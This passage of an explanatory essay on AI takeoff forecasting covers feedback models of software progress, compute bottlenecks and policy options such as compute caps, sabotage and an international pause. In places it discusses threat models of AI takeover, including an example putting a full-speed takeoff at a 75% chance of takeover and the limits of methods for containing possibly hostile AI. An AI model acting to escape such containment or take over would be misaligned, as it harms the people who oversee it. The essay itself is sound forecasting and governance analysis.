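Errors in the three gaps are also likely to run in the same direction, because a forecaster who is too optimistic about how easily AI acquires research skill will probably be too optimistic about all three. The errors would then offset each other less often than independent errors would. Kokotajlo and Lifland partly built this into the simulation by giving a correlation of 0.8 to the two human-only times that lead up to the superhuman AI researcher, one starting from the superhuman coder and the other from an AI that matches the median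 researcher. They also calculated the later times from the earlier ones, so a simulated takeoff that starts slowly tends to stay slow.

The simulation holds the speedups fixed, which is one of its stated limitations. The published intervals therefore leave out uncertainty about the speedups, even though the 90% interval for the speedup of 25 ran from 8 to 139 by one method and from 5 to 112 by the other. If all four speedups were half as large, every simulated takeoff would last twice as long, and the median would rise from thirteen months to twenty-six.

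They also left out growth in computing power, which matters little in a takeoff of a few months but a great deal in one that lasts decades, so the slowest outcomes are too slow. The model that replaced this one, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), includes this growth and directly estimates how fast AI's research taste improves. With Lifland's inputs, its median takeoff is longer, and very fast and very slow takeoffs are both less likely, but it still gives a 38% chance of a takeoff at least as fast as the old median.

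## How do feedback models estimate takeoff length?

A feedback model calculates how fast research goes, whereas the *AI 2027* forecasters guessed a speedup for each milestone. Better AI does more research, and the research produces better AI. The strength of this loop determines how long the takeoff lasts.

Davidson built an early feedback model for his 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. As *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* explains, the model ranks all AI systems by the effective compute used to train them. Takeoff runs from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them. Suppose this requires 10,000 times more effective compute. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, takeoff would last four years. But AI takes over more of the work on software and chips along the way, which speeds up that growth. If growth averaged about 21-fold a year, takeoff would last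 three years. Davidson's middle estimate was about three years.

Several later models estimate what would happen if the supply of chips stayed fixed and only software improved. New chip factories take years to build, so a takeoff lasting months would have to come mainly from software.

### When progress accelerates

Eth and Davidson illustrate the loop with a toy example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough ideas to double the efficiency of AI software. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers. The easiest ideas have now been found, so the next doubling takes more papers. If it takes six, the two researchers need three months. If the doubling after that takes eighteen, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress is slowing.

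But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half, and each later doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. Infinitely many such doublings would fit within eight months, although real software would reach physical limits first. Doublings get faster if each needs fewer than twice as many papers as the last, and slower if each needs more, because the number of researchers also doubles each time.

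Economists write the same idea as a formula, in which S is software efficiency and R is research effort:

growth rate of S = constant × R^λ × S^(−β)

The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers working side by side duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, R rises in proportion to S, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many researchers. Putting S in place of R gives:

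growth rate of S = constant × S^(λ−β)

Growth therefore accelerates if the returns to software research, r = λ/β, are above 1. Forecasters call continued acceleration with a fixed stock of chips a software intelligence explosion.

Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, so r is 1.2. Ten doublings multiply S by 1,024, which doubles the growth rate, since 1,024^0.1 is 2. If λ is 0.4, r is 0.8 and the same ten doublings halve the growth rate. If the first doubling takes a month, all ten take about seven and a half months in the first case and fourteen in the second. So a small change in r across the threshold doesn't make a dramatic difference at first, but it matters more later. In the first case, the formula makes S infinite after about fifteen months, while in the second each doubling takes longer than the last.

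Forecasters can estimate r while people still do the research. If research effort and software efficiency both grow steadily, the formula implies that r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Eth and Davidson collected estimates that the research group Epoch AI made this way. The central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for computer vision, 1.6 for the amount of data that game-playing AI needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. They considered computer vision the most relevant to advanced AI, but even that estimate had a range of 0.8 to 2.4.

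They raised their overall estimate to between 1 and 4, because these figures miss most improvements in what AI can do. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers' supply of chips was growing rapidly during the period of the historical gains, and the added chips may account for some of those gains.

Software can improve quickly for a while even if r is below 1. Eth and Davidson considered a case where r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about thirtyfold in about 300 days. If r is 3 instead, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

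### How much progress fits into a year

Davidson and Houlden, in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), turned this loop into a forecast. They start when a company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally able AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast. They then hold computing power fixed and calculate how many years of AI progress, at the recent pace, software alone would deliver in one year. The answer depends on four inputs:

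| Input | Low | Median | High | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speedup of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 | Surveys, lists of possible gains, a simple economic formula |
| Returns to software research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 | Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision, adjusted five times |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of recent progress | 6 | 11 | 16 | Comparison with human learning, then guesses |
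| Effect of adding researchers in parallel, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Assumed penalties for duplicated work and scarce chips |

One survey of researchers implied an initial speedup of 10x when it asked about the total and 28x when it asked about each source of gain separately. Kokotajlo and Lifland's survey about working with fewer chips implied 21x. An economic formula gave 15x, combining a 5.5x gain from thinking 30 times faster with a 2.8x gain from having 30 times as many researchers. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8x, partly because weaker AI would already have found the easiest improvements.

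The estimate of r starts at 1.4, the figure for computer vision. It doubles to 2.8 because more efficient training also lets a company train more capable AI, and rises to 4 to account for improvements made after the main training run. It then falls to 3 because the supply of chips for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers would no longer have ever larger machines to invent new methods for. Subtracting 0.5 for ideas that people will have used up by about 2030 leaves 1.2.

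The conclusion depends on individual steps in this calculation. Without the doubling for capability, the result is about 0.6, and progress slows down. The evidence for that doubling comes from small machine-learning experiments, which suggest a factor of 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5.

The distance to the limits is even less certain. By one estimate, a person's brain performs about 10^24 operations while learning over a lifetime. Davidson and Houlden suppose that training the first AI to automate research takes 10^28 operations, so matching human efficiency would be a 10,000-fold gain, which they widen to a range of 100 to a million. They then list ways to learn more efficiently than a person does. For example, better teaching material might improve efficiency 3 to 300 times, and freedom from the brain's physical constraints 3 to 100 times. Multiplying all the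 gains on the list gives a total between 10^4 and 10^14, but Davidson and Houlden reduce the upper figure to 10^10 because it seemed extreme and some items might overlap. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so they count each factor of ten as a year of progress.

The simulation draws a value for each input and repeats a short calculation. The first doubling of software takes the estimated recent doubling time of three months, divided by the initial speedup. Each later doubling takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before, while r falls by a fixed amount each time and reaches zero at the limits. Because p is well below 1, acceleration is gentler than in Eth and Davidson's examples. With r at 3 and p at 0.3, the next doubling takes 87% as long as the last, compared with 63% if p were 1.

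Thousands of such runs are a Monte Carlo simulation, which shows what the ranges of the inputs imply for the result. Davidson and Houlden report these chances:

| Progress, at the recent pace | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

They trust these figures to one significant digit at most, so the figures are rounded to "about 60%" and "about 20%". For scale, about three years passed between GPT-2 and ChatGPT, and about three more between ChatGPT and OpenAI's reasoning model o3.

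A rough check suggests that the results depend heavily on the initial speedup. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software, so three years of overall progress requires six years of software progress. A constant speedup of 6 would deliver this in a year. Their range gives equal chances to equal ratios, so a speedup between 2 and 4 is as likely as one between 16 and 32. This implies a 60% chance that the speedup is at least 6. Ten years of progress in a year would need a speedup of 20, which has a 17% chance. Both probabilities are very close to the published ones. The match is partly luck, because some runs accelerate and others slow down, but someone who rejects the range for the initial speedup should also expect quite different results.

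Davidson and Houlden tried two variations. Allowing time to retrain each new generation of AI hardly changed the results. Starting from present-day AI and letting the speedup build up over five years raised the chance of ten years' progress in one year to 32%, probably because that version also uses a higher r and puts the limits further away.

When Davidson posted the paper online, one reader complained that its equations and simulations made crude inputs look well founded. The reader asked why improvements to the brain's learning algorithm should be worth a factor of 3 to 30 rather than 300 or 3 million. Davidson replied that the model was only four lines of code, and that the paper was long because it estimated each input in several ways. Explicit equations also let other people substitute their own inputs. But he agreed that his range for the limits was much too narrow, and he removed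 the word "exactly" from the paper's description of what it would estimate.

Another reader found an arithmetic mistake in the list of gains. Davidson kept the main results but also tested a wider range, in which gains beyond human learning could reach 10^16 instead of 10^10. This raised the chance of ten years' progress in one year by about ten percentage points and barely changed the chance of three years' progress. The complaint about the limits therefore weakens the 18% estimate much more than the 57% estimate. The 57% estimate also has a weakness, because the initial speedup depends largely on the same kind of survey answers as the speedups in *AI 2027*.

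### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project built its December 2025 model around a different quantity, research taste. The model has three stages:

- **Automating coding.** The model extrapolates METR's measurements of how long a coding task AI can complete, adjusting for changes in computing power, staff and AI's own help. The stage ends with the automated coder.
- **Automating research taste.** The time from automated coder to superhuman AI researcher depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good AI's taste already is, and how fast it improves.
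- **Self-improvement.** AI now does all the research, and the model follows it to superintelligence and eventually to the limits of intelligence.

In the last stage, coding gradually stops mattering because the project has more code than it can test. The fastest takeoffs then usually require what the AI Futures Project calls a taste-only singularity, in which improvements in research taste alone make each doubling of the AI R&D speedup quicker than the last. Whether this happens depends on how much more the best researchers get from an experiment than median researchers do, how quickly AI's taste improves as effective compute grows, and how quickly ideas get harder to find.

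With Lifland's median inputs, each doubling would take 20% longer than the one before if taste were the only thing improving. That corresponds to an r of about 0.8 by the formula from Eth and Davidson's examples. In the *AI 2027* forecast, each doubling took about 30% less time than the one before. But the uncertainty is large. Doublings get faster in 38% of simulations, and in 17% they speed up at least as sharply as in *AI 2027*.

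A takeoff without a taste-only singularity can still reach superintelligence, because computing power can keep growing in the model. The modelled time from superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence can therefore be a few months, or much longer if progress has to wait for more chips. The model's median time from automated coder to superintelligence is more than three years. Lifland's own median is shorter, partly because companies with abundant AI labour could shift towards research that needs fewer chips.

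The AI Futures Project says that only some of its model's inputs are grounded in data and the rest are intuitive guesses. The best measurements concern the first stage, before takeoff begins. Even there, the forecasters had to guess how long a task AI must be able to complete to count as an automated coder. To estimate how fast research taste will improve, they looked at how quickly AI had passed through the human range on other measures, which assumes that taste will behave similarly. They also describe the model's conversion from research skill to general ability as very rough, which matters because superintelligence is defined by general ability.

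METR (2026), in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, counted 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model and 8 in its own. One parameter in the AI Futures Model, which controls whether each doubling in task length gets easier, could move the arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. This changes when takeoff starts and also affects takeoff length, because early arrival and fast takeoff tend to occur together in the simulations. Among runs that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% have doublings that speed up more sharply than in *AI 2027*, about twice the share among all runs.

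Kokotajlo isn't sure this link is right, because if automation comes late, companies will have accumulated far more chips by then, and takeoff could be extremely fast. He trusts the model less on takeoff than on dates. When the model came out, he thought disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more than better evidence about any single input.

### Does computing power cap the speedup?

The main dispute about how to model takeoff is over chips for experiments. Sceptics argue that a fixed supply of chips would limit how fast progress can go, however many AI researchers a company runs.

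Davidson, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), sets out the objection with a formula that economists use for factories. Let L be the amount of research labour and K the computing power for experiments, each equal to 1 today:

speed of progress = (½ K^ρ + ½ L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ describes how easily labour can replace computing power. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows, so with K fixed at 1 the speed cannot exceed 2^(−1/ρ). This cap is twice today's speed if ρ is −1, about 6 times at −0.4, 32 times at −0.2 and 1,024 times at −0.1. If ρ is zero, there is no cap.

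Epoch AI's version of the objection uses a ρ of −0.4, from a study of American manufacturing. That value would cap the speedup at 6, below even the median initial speedup of 8 in Davidson and Houlden's model. Kokotajlo and Lifland's speedup of 2,000 for superintelligence would require a ρ above about −0.09.

Davidson gives several reasons to expect a weaker bottleneck in AI research than in factories. Economists typically study cases where the ratio of labour to equipment changes about twofold, while a takeoff would change it by many factors of ten. They also study the effect of adding workers, whereas AI researchers would become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. Better algorithms also make each experiment need less compute, so the same chips can run more experiments.

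Davidson argues that algorithms kept improving over the past decade even though training runs grew faster than the world's supply of chips, making experiments near the size of the largest runs scarcer. This is his reply to the objection that only such experiments matter and that the share of available chips each one needs doesn't fall. It seems to me his best argument because it appeals to something that happened. His claim that a cap below 10 is implausible has weaker support, since it relies on what he and other researchers imagine they could do with unlimited labour.

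Davidson concludes that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0, and concedes that 0, the value in Forethought's models, is probably a little too high. For values in that range, the bottleneck hardly matters until AI supplies about 100,000 times as much research labour as people do. He gives a 10–40% chance that effective compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to study how easily labour can replace computing power. Chips became much cheaper relative to wages in those years. If companies responded by using far more computing power per employee, the two are probably easy to substitute. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 if labour can readily replace computing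 power and below 1 if research needs both. Their estimate was 2.58, which implies that limited computing power would not cap progress.

They then repeated the analysis on the assumption that researchers need experiments near the size of the largest models. Those experiments had become more expensive relative to wages, and the estimate fell to −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, adding labour without adding experiments achieves nothing. The same 27 observations therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether research requires experiments of that size.

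The data are also thin. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training. This assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. By contrast, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs.

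Scarce chips can prevent acceleration even without a cap. When ρ is zero, research effort equals L^α × K^(1−α), where α is the weight of labour. Only L grows as software improves, so r becomes λα/β. Davidson and Houlden's medians correspond to a λ of 0.6, an α of 0.5 and a β of 0.25, which makes r 1.2. If α were a third instead, r would be 0.8. Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) gives labour a weight of about a third, and finds that allowing for computing power cuts the returns roughly threefold, to below 1. They propose experiments to settle the question, such as giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets.

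### Newer estimates of the feedback

Two models from autumn 2026 use more recent data. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects to treating a better AI as equivalent to more copies of a worse one. That assumption implies that enough first-year computer science students could outperform Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

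Tadepalli's model separates efficiency, the amount of work AI does per unit of computing power, from capability, the share of research tasks it can do. Software progress keeps accelerating only if the returns to both are above 1. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still have to do hold up research, while improving only capability spreads the same AI labour over more tasks.

The central estimate of returns is 3.45 for capability but only 1.07 for efficiency. The efficiency figure is efficiency growth of 0.92 a year divided by research staff growth of 0.86, both on a logarithmic scale. Both returns exceed 1 in 49% of simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, since the inputs are noisy and come from a period when people did most of the research. The model leaves out computing power for experiments.

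The result depends most on how fast efficiency is improving. None of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest improvement produce an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fifth with the fastest. Knowing this rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

Cunningham and colleagues ask how much a better AI raises research productivity, whatever the reason, so they don't have to choose a formula for how labour and chips combine. In their calculation, progress sustains its own acceleration if a one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many tests, makes research at least 15% more productive. Engineers' reports suggest a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, which was not yet enough, but the figure has been rising.

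Acceleration might stop before superintelligence if AI improves only some of the algorithms that training depends on, because the others eventually hold back the whole process. For instance, a chip program that already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency can only get twice as fast. AI might also become excellent at improving algorithms without improving as quickly at other work, perhaps because good data for that work are scarce. In that case, a forecast of the time to a superhuman AI researcher could be right even if a forecast of the time to superintelligence is far too short.

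### Comparing the results

The models produce different kinds of output, and only some of them give a length:

| Model | Start and end | Result | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks, to all of them | Median of about 3 years | Grows |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | Superhuman coder to superintelligence | Median of 13 months | Fixed |
| Davidson and Houlden | Automated AI research, to 3 years' worth of further progress | 57% chance within a year | Fixed |
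| AI Futures Model, Lifland's inputs | Automated coder to superintelligence | 26% chance within 1 year, 43% within 3 | Grows |

Davidson and Houlden's end point is an amount of progress, so it must be converted before it can be compared with the others. They cite Greenblatt's rough estimate that six years of progress would produce AI researchers about three times as far above the top human expert as that expert is above the median one. This exceeds the threshold for a superintelligent AI researcher, which is twice the gap between the top and median experts.

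The models can be compared more directly by the chance each gives of a takeoff at least as fast as the *AI 2027* median. That chance is 50% in the original forecast, by definition, and 38% in the AI Futures Model. Davidson and Houlden calculate roughly 20% for their model. They consider their starting point similar to the superhuman coder, so the difference probably doesn't come mainly from the choice of milestone.

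Davidson and Houlden's model gives a slower takeoff than the AI Futures Model, even though its higher r would by itself make it faster (their median is 1.2, and the AI Futures Model's equivalent is about 0.8). One likely reason is that they hold computing power fixed. In the online discussion of the paper, Davidson guessed that tripling computing power would make the later part of the takeoff two to three times as fast.

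Davidson and Houlden also assume that nobody pauses to understand new developments, check that the AI is safe or assess legal risks. Any time a company spends on those things would add to the takeoff lengths their model produces.

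## How does a strategy lengthen or shorten takeoff?

To estimate takeoff length under a strategy, forecasters first need a takeoff that nobody slows down. *AI 2040* supplies one in its chapter on Plan D, the race. Hamamoto reports this schedule, in which the speedup is the pace of software research relative to the pace in 2026:

| Date | Level | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2030 | Automated coder | 5 |
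| Mid-2030 | Superhuman AI researcher | 25 |
| Late 2030 | AI that dominates top human experts | 250 |
| Late 2030 | Superintelligent AI researcher | 2,000 |
| Early 2031 | Superintelligence | 10,000 |

Running the *AI 2027* formula for calendar time backwards gives a rough estimate of the research in each stretch. The first half-year covers about 5 years' worth at the 2026 pace, the next five months nearly 50, and the last three months about 1,000. These figures are very approximate because the schedule gives dates only by season. Nearly all the research therefore comes at the end, when it goes fastest. A rule that held the speedup at 5 throughout the first stretch would lengthen it from six months to a year, while one that held it at 250 throughout the last stretch would lengthen that from three months to about four years.

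Takeoff is measured from the arrival of the automated coder. If a government delayed that arrival by two years and then added one year to the period after it, takeoff would be only one year longer.

### Spending a lead

A company that is ahead can slow down until its nearest rival catches up. If the rival's pace doesn't change, a six-month lead allows six months of delay, whether the leader stops completely or spreads the slowdown over a longer period. After that, the leader has to speed up again or fall behind.

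For his version of Plan C, Greenblatt assumed in 2025 that the leading company would have a lead of two to nine months to use. The gap between the top companies now looks smaller. *AI 2027* predicted three to nine months, but according to Hamamoto it has been closer to zero to two. The AI Futures Project doesn't expect the winner of a race to have much of a lead, or to give it up voluntarily. This fits Lifland's median estimates, in which takeoff is only about five weeks longer under Plan C than under Plan D. In the Plan C chapter, the leading company pauses just before full automation, but its competitors catch up, China gets closer, and the company resumes.

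*How to pace the US frontier*, published by the AI Futures Project in August 2026, estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months. But it estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because Chinese companies use American algorithms and train their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation. With nothing new to copy, they would progress at between a third and two thirds of their present pace.

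The group concludes that domestic regulation can add "at most a year or so" unless China also slows down. Lifland's median takeoff is about half a year longer under Plan C+ than under Plan D, so he may expect the government to use only part of that time.

Racing may not preserve the American lead either. American companies cannot yet keep out a determined foreign intelligence service, so China could steal a superhuman AI soon after an American company built it. The AI Futures Project argues that slowing development while rushing to improve security might leave the United States further ahead when it matters.

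### Four ways to slow down at home

*How to pace the US frontier* came out shortly after more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research. It offers four options, roughly in order of difficulty, and recommends choosing either the second or the third, but not both.

The simplest way to lengthen takeoff is a temporary pause. The government could require companies to use all their computing power to run finished models for customers, leaving none to train new ones. Some progress would continue, because companies could generate training data before the pause and their engineers could keep finding ways to run existing models on less computing power.

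Under the second option, companies would have to devote at least, say, 70% of their computing power to inference for customers and 25% to safety research, and publish the results of that research and most of the code. Because of the publication requirement, auditors would not need to decide what counts as safety research. A company that used the 25% to improve its products would be giving its discoveries to competitors for free.

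That leaves 5% for making AI more capable. The AI Futures Project assumes that the safety research would add as much progress as another 5%, for an effective total of 10%. Kokotajlo proposed a similar figure to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2026. Hamamoto reports that he cited estimates that the leading companies use about half their computing power for AI research and development, and suggested cutting this to around 10%.

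The best guess in *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026) is that a tenfold cut would slow the intelligence explosion by a factor of 6, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast software is improving now. If equal proportional cuts have equal proportional effects, a fivefold cut would slow takeoff by a factor of about 3.5, with an 80% interval of 2.4 to 4.3. A one-year takeoff would then last about three and a half years.

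That is far longer than the lead over China would allow. If the United States imposed a domestic cap on computing power and China kept going, the United States would have to relax the cap after about a year or lose first place. So the size of the lead probably matters more than the exact effect of the cap.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate the effect of scarcer computing power differently, using the length of tasks AI can complete. Both task length and computing power have grown at a steady rate since 2019. In their model, algorithms improve because companies invest in computing power, so the growth rate of task length is proportional to that of computing power. If computing power grew half as fast, each doubling of task length would take twice as long. But their model rules out an explosion driven by software alone, so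 it is more useful for the years before takeoff than for a takeoff like the one in the race schedule.

The third option limits which AI models companies may use for research. The AI Futures Project suggests allowing only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. When AI improves slowly, a nine-month-old model is nearly as good as a new one, so the rule would slow research only a little. In the race schedule, the speedup rises from 5 to 250 or more in nine months, and the rule would cause a much longer delay. If the automated coder, the superhuman researcher and the superintelligent researcher were each needed to build the next level, the waiting periods alone would add up to 27 months. The group hopes that people who doubt a fast takeoff will accept the rule, because they would expect it to change little.

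A fixed share of computing power, by contrast, adds most of its extra time at fairly low levels of capability. The group would rather have that time late in the takeoff, when there is more danger and smarter AIs can help with safety research.

The fourth option, which the group considers best in principle, limits risk. Independent assessors with an employee's access would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the company would have to keep that chance below a maximum. A company could move quickly when it had good evidence of safety, so the rule has no fixed effect on takeoff length.

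In the group's example, a full-speed takeoff would take 1.5 years to reach AI that dominates top experts and would carry a 75% chance of AI takeover. If regulation could lower that chance to 40%, the risk limit for each of three companies would average about 1% a month. At that rate, their combined risk would reach 40% after roughly 17 months. If the regulation also stretched takeoff to 30 months, the monthly limit would have to be nearer 0.6%. Slowing down reduces the total risk only if the monthly risk falls by a larger factor than the number of months grows.

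This option also depends most on the assessors' judgement. The companies would press them for lenient estimates, and a hostile government could use strict ones to punish a company it disliked. A limit on computing power is harder to abuse because it applies to every company in the same way.

The group is confident that strict limits would be worthwhile from around the arrival of the automated coder. Its members' median forecasts for that milestone fall between 2027 and 2030. They disagree about whether to start them now. Starting now would mostly delay the automated coder and would lengthen takeoff by less, and it might use up some of the lead before the most dangerous period. But a government that waits for the automated coder may change its mind, or keep arguing about whether the milestone has arrived until more dangerous ones have passed.

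### Sabotage

Sabotage lengthens takeoff by making the lead last longer. If the United States is six months ahead and stops, China catches up in a year at half its present pace and in two years at a quarter. Lifland's median takeoff under Plan B is about one year longer than under the race if the sabotage is cyber, and two years longer if it is kinetic. To add two years with a six-month lead, kinetic attacks would have to slow China to about a quarter of its present pace. Cyberattacks would have to slow it only to about half, which might happen anyway if China had no new American models to learn from.

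This calculation assumes that China doesn't retaliate. Attacks on American data centres would slow American research too, which would lengthen takeoff but also shrink the lead and leave less opportunity for careful safety work. In the Plan B chapter, the president's final choice comes by 2031, about when the race would have produced superintelligence, so the sabotage there gains much less time than Lifland's medians suggest.

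The extra time also depends on the government carrying out the slowdown. Hamamoto reports that the *AI 2040* team worries politicians would adopt the sabotage without the slowdown. Takeoff would then be no longer than in a race.

### Where the six years come from

If both countries slow down together and each can check on the other, neither has to worry about losing a lead. The AI Futures Project thinks an international agreement could provide years, and possibly decades, of extra time.

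In the Plan A chapters, governments stop all new training in 2029 and let it resume in 2030 under a ceiling on capability. As *Introducing Plan A* explains, the United States and China raise the ceiling together and at the same rate. The Consortium, the countries that have joined the deal, steers companies towards bigger training runs and away from better algorithms, because a government can switch off a data centre but can't recall a leaked algorithm. The ceiling rises until the pause in 2035.

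Lifland's six-year takeoff estimate ends at takeover-capable AI. The choice of end point changes the length of takeoff by only months in a race, because the capability levels come so close together, but under Plan A it can do so by years. Six years after the automated coder arrives in the race schedule is early 2036. In the scenario, that is soon after AI catches up with top experts, and roughly when methods for safely containing possibly hostile AI start to reach their limits. So Lifland most likely expects takeover-capable AI at around the level where the scenario pauses, which would put most of the five-year pause after his end point.

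The match isn't exact, because a halt to training in 2029 would probably delay the automated coder beyond early 2030, and Lifland also allows for worse agreements than the one in the scenario. But his estimate doesn't imply superintelligence by 2036.

Larsen's ratio would also stretch a one-year race to six years, but the estimate probably doesn't come from it, because Plan A doesn't cut computing power tenfold. In the scenario, the world has AI chips equivalent to about 200 million H100s (an Nvidia chip) at the start of 2029 and 60 billion in 2034. Progress is slow because of the ceiling, and regulators decide how quickly to raise it. They can't wait indefinitely, though, because someone might cheat or the agreement might collapse.

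### Hidden chips

According to Hamamoto, in the main text of *AI 2040* each side is confident by the end of 2029 that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI computing power. Scott Alexander writes in *Introducing Plan A* that the team expects to locate 98.5% of existing chips. He supposes that China uses the 1.5% of its chips that aren't located to train a dangerous military AI, and says the team calculates that this project would need "somewhere north of a decade" to gain a decisive advantage.

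One branch of the scenario is about a secret Chinese project. A reader took this branch to mean that the project would match top experts in about 2043 and reach superintelligence in about 2044, and asked why it would need more than ten years to do what a race does in one. The AI Futures Project replied that the secret project has only about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while AI research worldwide uses roughly 100 million at the start of 2029.

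Larsen's ratio provides a rough check. Suppose one leading company has a quarter of those 100 million, which is 50 times as many as the secret project has. If the ratio still holds for a cut that large, the project would go about 21 times slower (range 8 to 34), and a one-year takeoff would last about 21 years. The project could also read everyone else's published research, which should shorten that, so fourteen years, from 2030 to 2044, is plausible.

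But the estimate depends heavily on what the percentages refer to. If China owned a sixth of the world's AI chips, 1.5% of its stock would be 500,000 H100-equivalents, the number in the branch. If a country could instead hide 1% of the whole world's stock, it would have 2 million. By the same ratio, four times the chips would make the project about three times as fast, so it would take about five years instead of fourteen. The secret project could then finish before the Consortium's pause ends. However, the scenario's inspectors later use satellite images to find about half of the untraced chips, and governments offer cash and an amnesty for the rest.

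A secret project could also skip years of work by stealing the weights of a leading model (the numbers that make up a trained AI). Larsen writes that governments must eventually agree on whether they can prevent such theft, and that if they can't, they should stay paused for longer in the real world than they do in the scenario. He adds that members of the team had different intuitions about secret projects and remain very uncertain. In its replies to readers, the AI Futures Project argued that other countries would very probably detect a project of this size, and that by 2040 lie detectors and better monitoring would show whether one existed.

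### Will the agreement last?

Alexander thinks the biggest danger of going slowly is that the agreement collapses early. Plan A needs it to last about eleven years, from 2029 to 2040. The START and New START treaties on nuclear weapons held for decades before Russia and the United States fell out over Ukraine, and New START expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran, Alexander writes, "barely made it two years".

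Small differences in the yearly risk of collapse add up over that time. At 5% a year, an agreement has a 74% chance of lasting six years and a 57% chance of lasting eleven. At 10% a year, the chances are 53% and 31%, and half of agreements would fail within about six and a half years. A forecaster who assumed a 10% yearly risk could therefore estimate a median takeoff of about six years without any view on how fast the ceiling should rise.

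The *AI 2040* team accepts that the deal might fail and discusses the risk in a supplement called *Deal Decline*. The plan addresses this risk partly by keeping to a schedule, so that safety research is well advanced if the deal fails, and partly by making it disadvantageous to leave.

The main penalty for breaking the deal is "mutually assured compute destruction". China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, each within easy reach of the other's forces. If the deal broke down, each side would lose much of its computing power to seizure or bombing. Governments might not agree to this, because they would have to put their most valuable industry where a rival could destroy it.

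The review *Plan A by AI 2040* notes that the scenario's agreements become much more stable once lie detection works well, because a leader who refuses a test looks guilty. One of the scenario's authors, answering readers, estimated about a two-in-three chance that a world like Plan A's would have such lie detectors. But in the scenario they become reliable only in 2037, eight years after the deal, which would be too late to help an agreement that failed as quickly as the one with Iran.

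If the agreement collapses, the remaining takeoff could also be faster than if nobody had signed it. Tom Davidson calls this "dry tinder". Under Plan A, companies build far more computing power than they are allowed to use for advancing AI, and if the rules fail, they can immediately redirect the rest to that work. By Larsen's ratio, ten times the computing power would shorten a one-year takeoff to about two months. In the scenario, the world's stock of computing power grows about 300-fold between 2029 and 2034. The threat to destroy data centres is supposed to prevent this sudden speedup, but it works only if someone carries it out during a crisis.

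Larsen takes the criticism seriously and suggests that a version of Plan A could limit computing power instead of algorithms. Someone at Lightcone who helped produce *AI 2040* prefers that version, and guessed in the online discussion that tight limits on chip supply would by themselves add 15 to 30 years in many cases. The AI Futures Project counts this version among about five plans that could compete with its own.

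### Better algorithms on small hardware

Another objection is that controls on data centres won't matter if researchers discover a much more efficient way to build AI. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one reader argued that somebody will probably find and publish an algorithm that makes AI superhuman on modest hardware. The reader wanted governments to restrict what AI researchers may publish, as they do with nuclear weapons, whereas Plan A requires researchers to publish nearly everything.

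The AI Futures Project replied that Plan A does try to slow the search for algorithms. A company that must publish its discoveries has less reason to pay for them, and regulators can forbid the most dangerous directions. It also argued that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe. Another participant pointed out that under a system of shared secrets, the American and Chinese governments would both know the algorithm, and each could run it without telling the other.

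It isn't clear that compulsory publication would slow research much. Academics publish for prestige, and many of the advances behind today's AI came from companies that shared their results freely. Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the scenario, conceded on a podcast that regulators would have to do most of the slowing. Another reader doubted they could, describing an overworked agency arguing with foreign governments for months over a training method that everyone has already copied. This reader thought regulating algorithms could at most halve the rate of progress, and trusted controls on chips and the machines that make them much more.
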